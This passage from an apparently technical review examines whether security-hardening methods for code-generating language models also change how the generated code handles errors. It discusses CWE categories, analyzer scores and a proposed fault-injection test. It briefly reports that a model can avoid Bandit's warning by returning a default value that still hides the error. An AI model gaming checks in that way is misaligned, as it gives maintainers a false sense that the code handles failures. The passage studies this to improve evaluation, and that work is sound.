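The CWE catalogue lists all of these mistakes: catching generic exceptions (CWE-396), detecting an error without acting on it (CWE-390) and failing open (CWE-636). A method such as SecPI, which trains models to look for any CWE, therefore targets better error handling directly. To find out whether security training also affects error handling as a side effect, researchers would have to study methods with a narrower target, such as training on injection flaws alone.

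Some hardened models write more error handling. For example, extra `try` blocks sometimes appeared after Localized Preference Optimization. These blocks don't show that the handling improved, because they could mean more programs like version 2.

In Kadam's comparison of 66 methods, prompting the model with rules for handling exceptions apparently did little for security on the CWEval tasks. This method, KPC, raised Gemma's Pylint score from 6.83 to 7.76, one of the larger gains, but the CWEval joint score was 48.1%, compared with 47.9% for a single shot. The evidence is only indirect, because the comparison did not measure whether KPC improved error handling.

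Analyzers are an unreliable guide to error handling. Pylint warns about catch-all handlers and Bandit warns about some that do nothing, but a model can avoid Bandit's warning by returning a default value, which still hides the error. Analyzers can also fail to detect that a revision removed defensive logic. Kadam cites an experiment on repeated revision in which, for this reason, adding a static-analysis check raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

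### Hiding details from attackers but not from maintainers

Detailed error messages help maintainers find faults, but they can also help attackers, as in MITRE's example of the missing profile. MITRE's catalogue lists this leak as CWE-209. A program can avoid the conflict by showing the visitor a short message with a reference number and logging the full error under the same number. The log also needs protection, because error details can include passwords or personal data.

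A security prompt could push a model towards simply discarding error details. CodeAssay's message instructed models not to expose the program's internals but did not instruct them to keep a record for maintainers. Code that returns "Something went wrong" and logs nothing would satisfy it. A smaller version of this mistake is easy to make in Python, where adding `from None` when raising a new exception hides the original one from the standard error report. The constructed report loader does this for a missing file, where the new message already identifies the problem, but doing the same after a database failure could hide the only useful information about the cause.

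How often hardened models make this trade is unknown. The experiments on SVEN, SafeCoder, PurpCode, SecPI, CodeAssay and one-sentence reminders don't report how many handlers catch everything, how many swallow errors or whether the logs would let a maintainer find a fault. Kadam's review excludes reliability, so its counts don't show whether other researchers have measured these things.

A direct test would give the same model the same tasks with and without security hardening, then cause failures while the resulting programs run, for example by deleting a file, cutting the network connection or filling the disk. It would separately score whether each program refuses unsafe access, what the user sees and whether the log identifies the cause. Some tasks should involve no untrusted input. If error handling improved on those tasks too, even though the hardening didn't call for it, that would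 be good evidence that hardening makes the model more careful in general.
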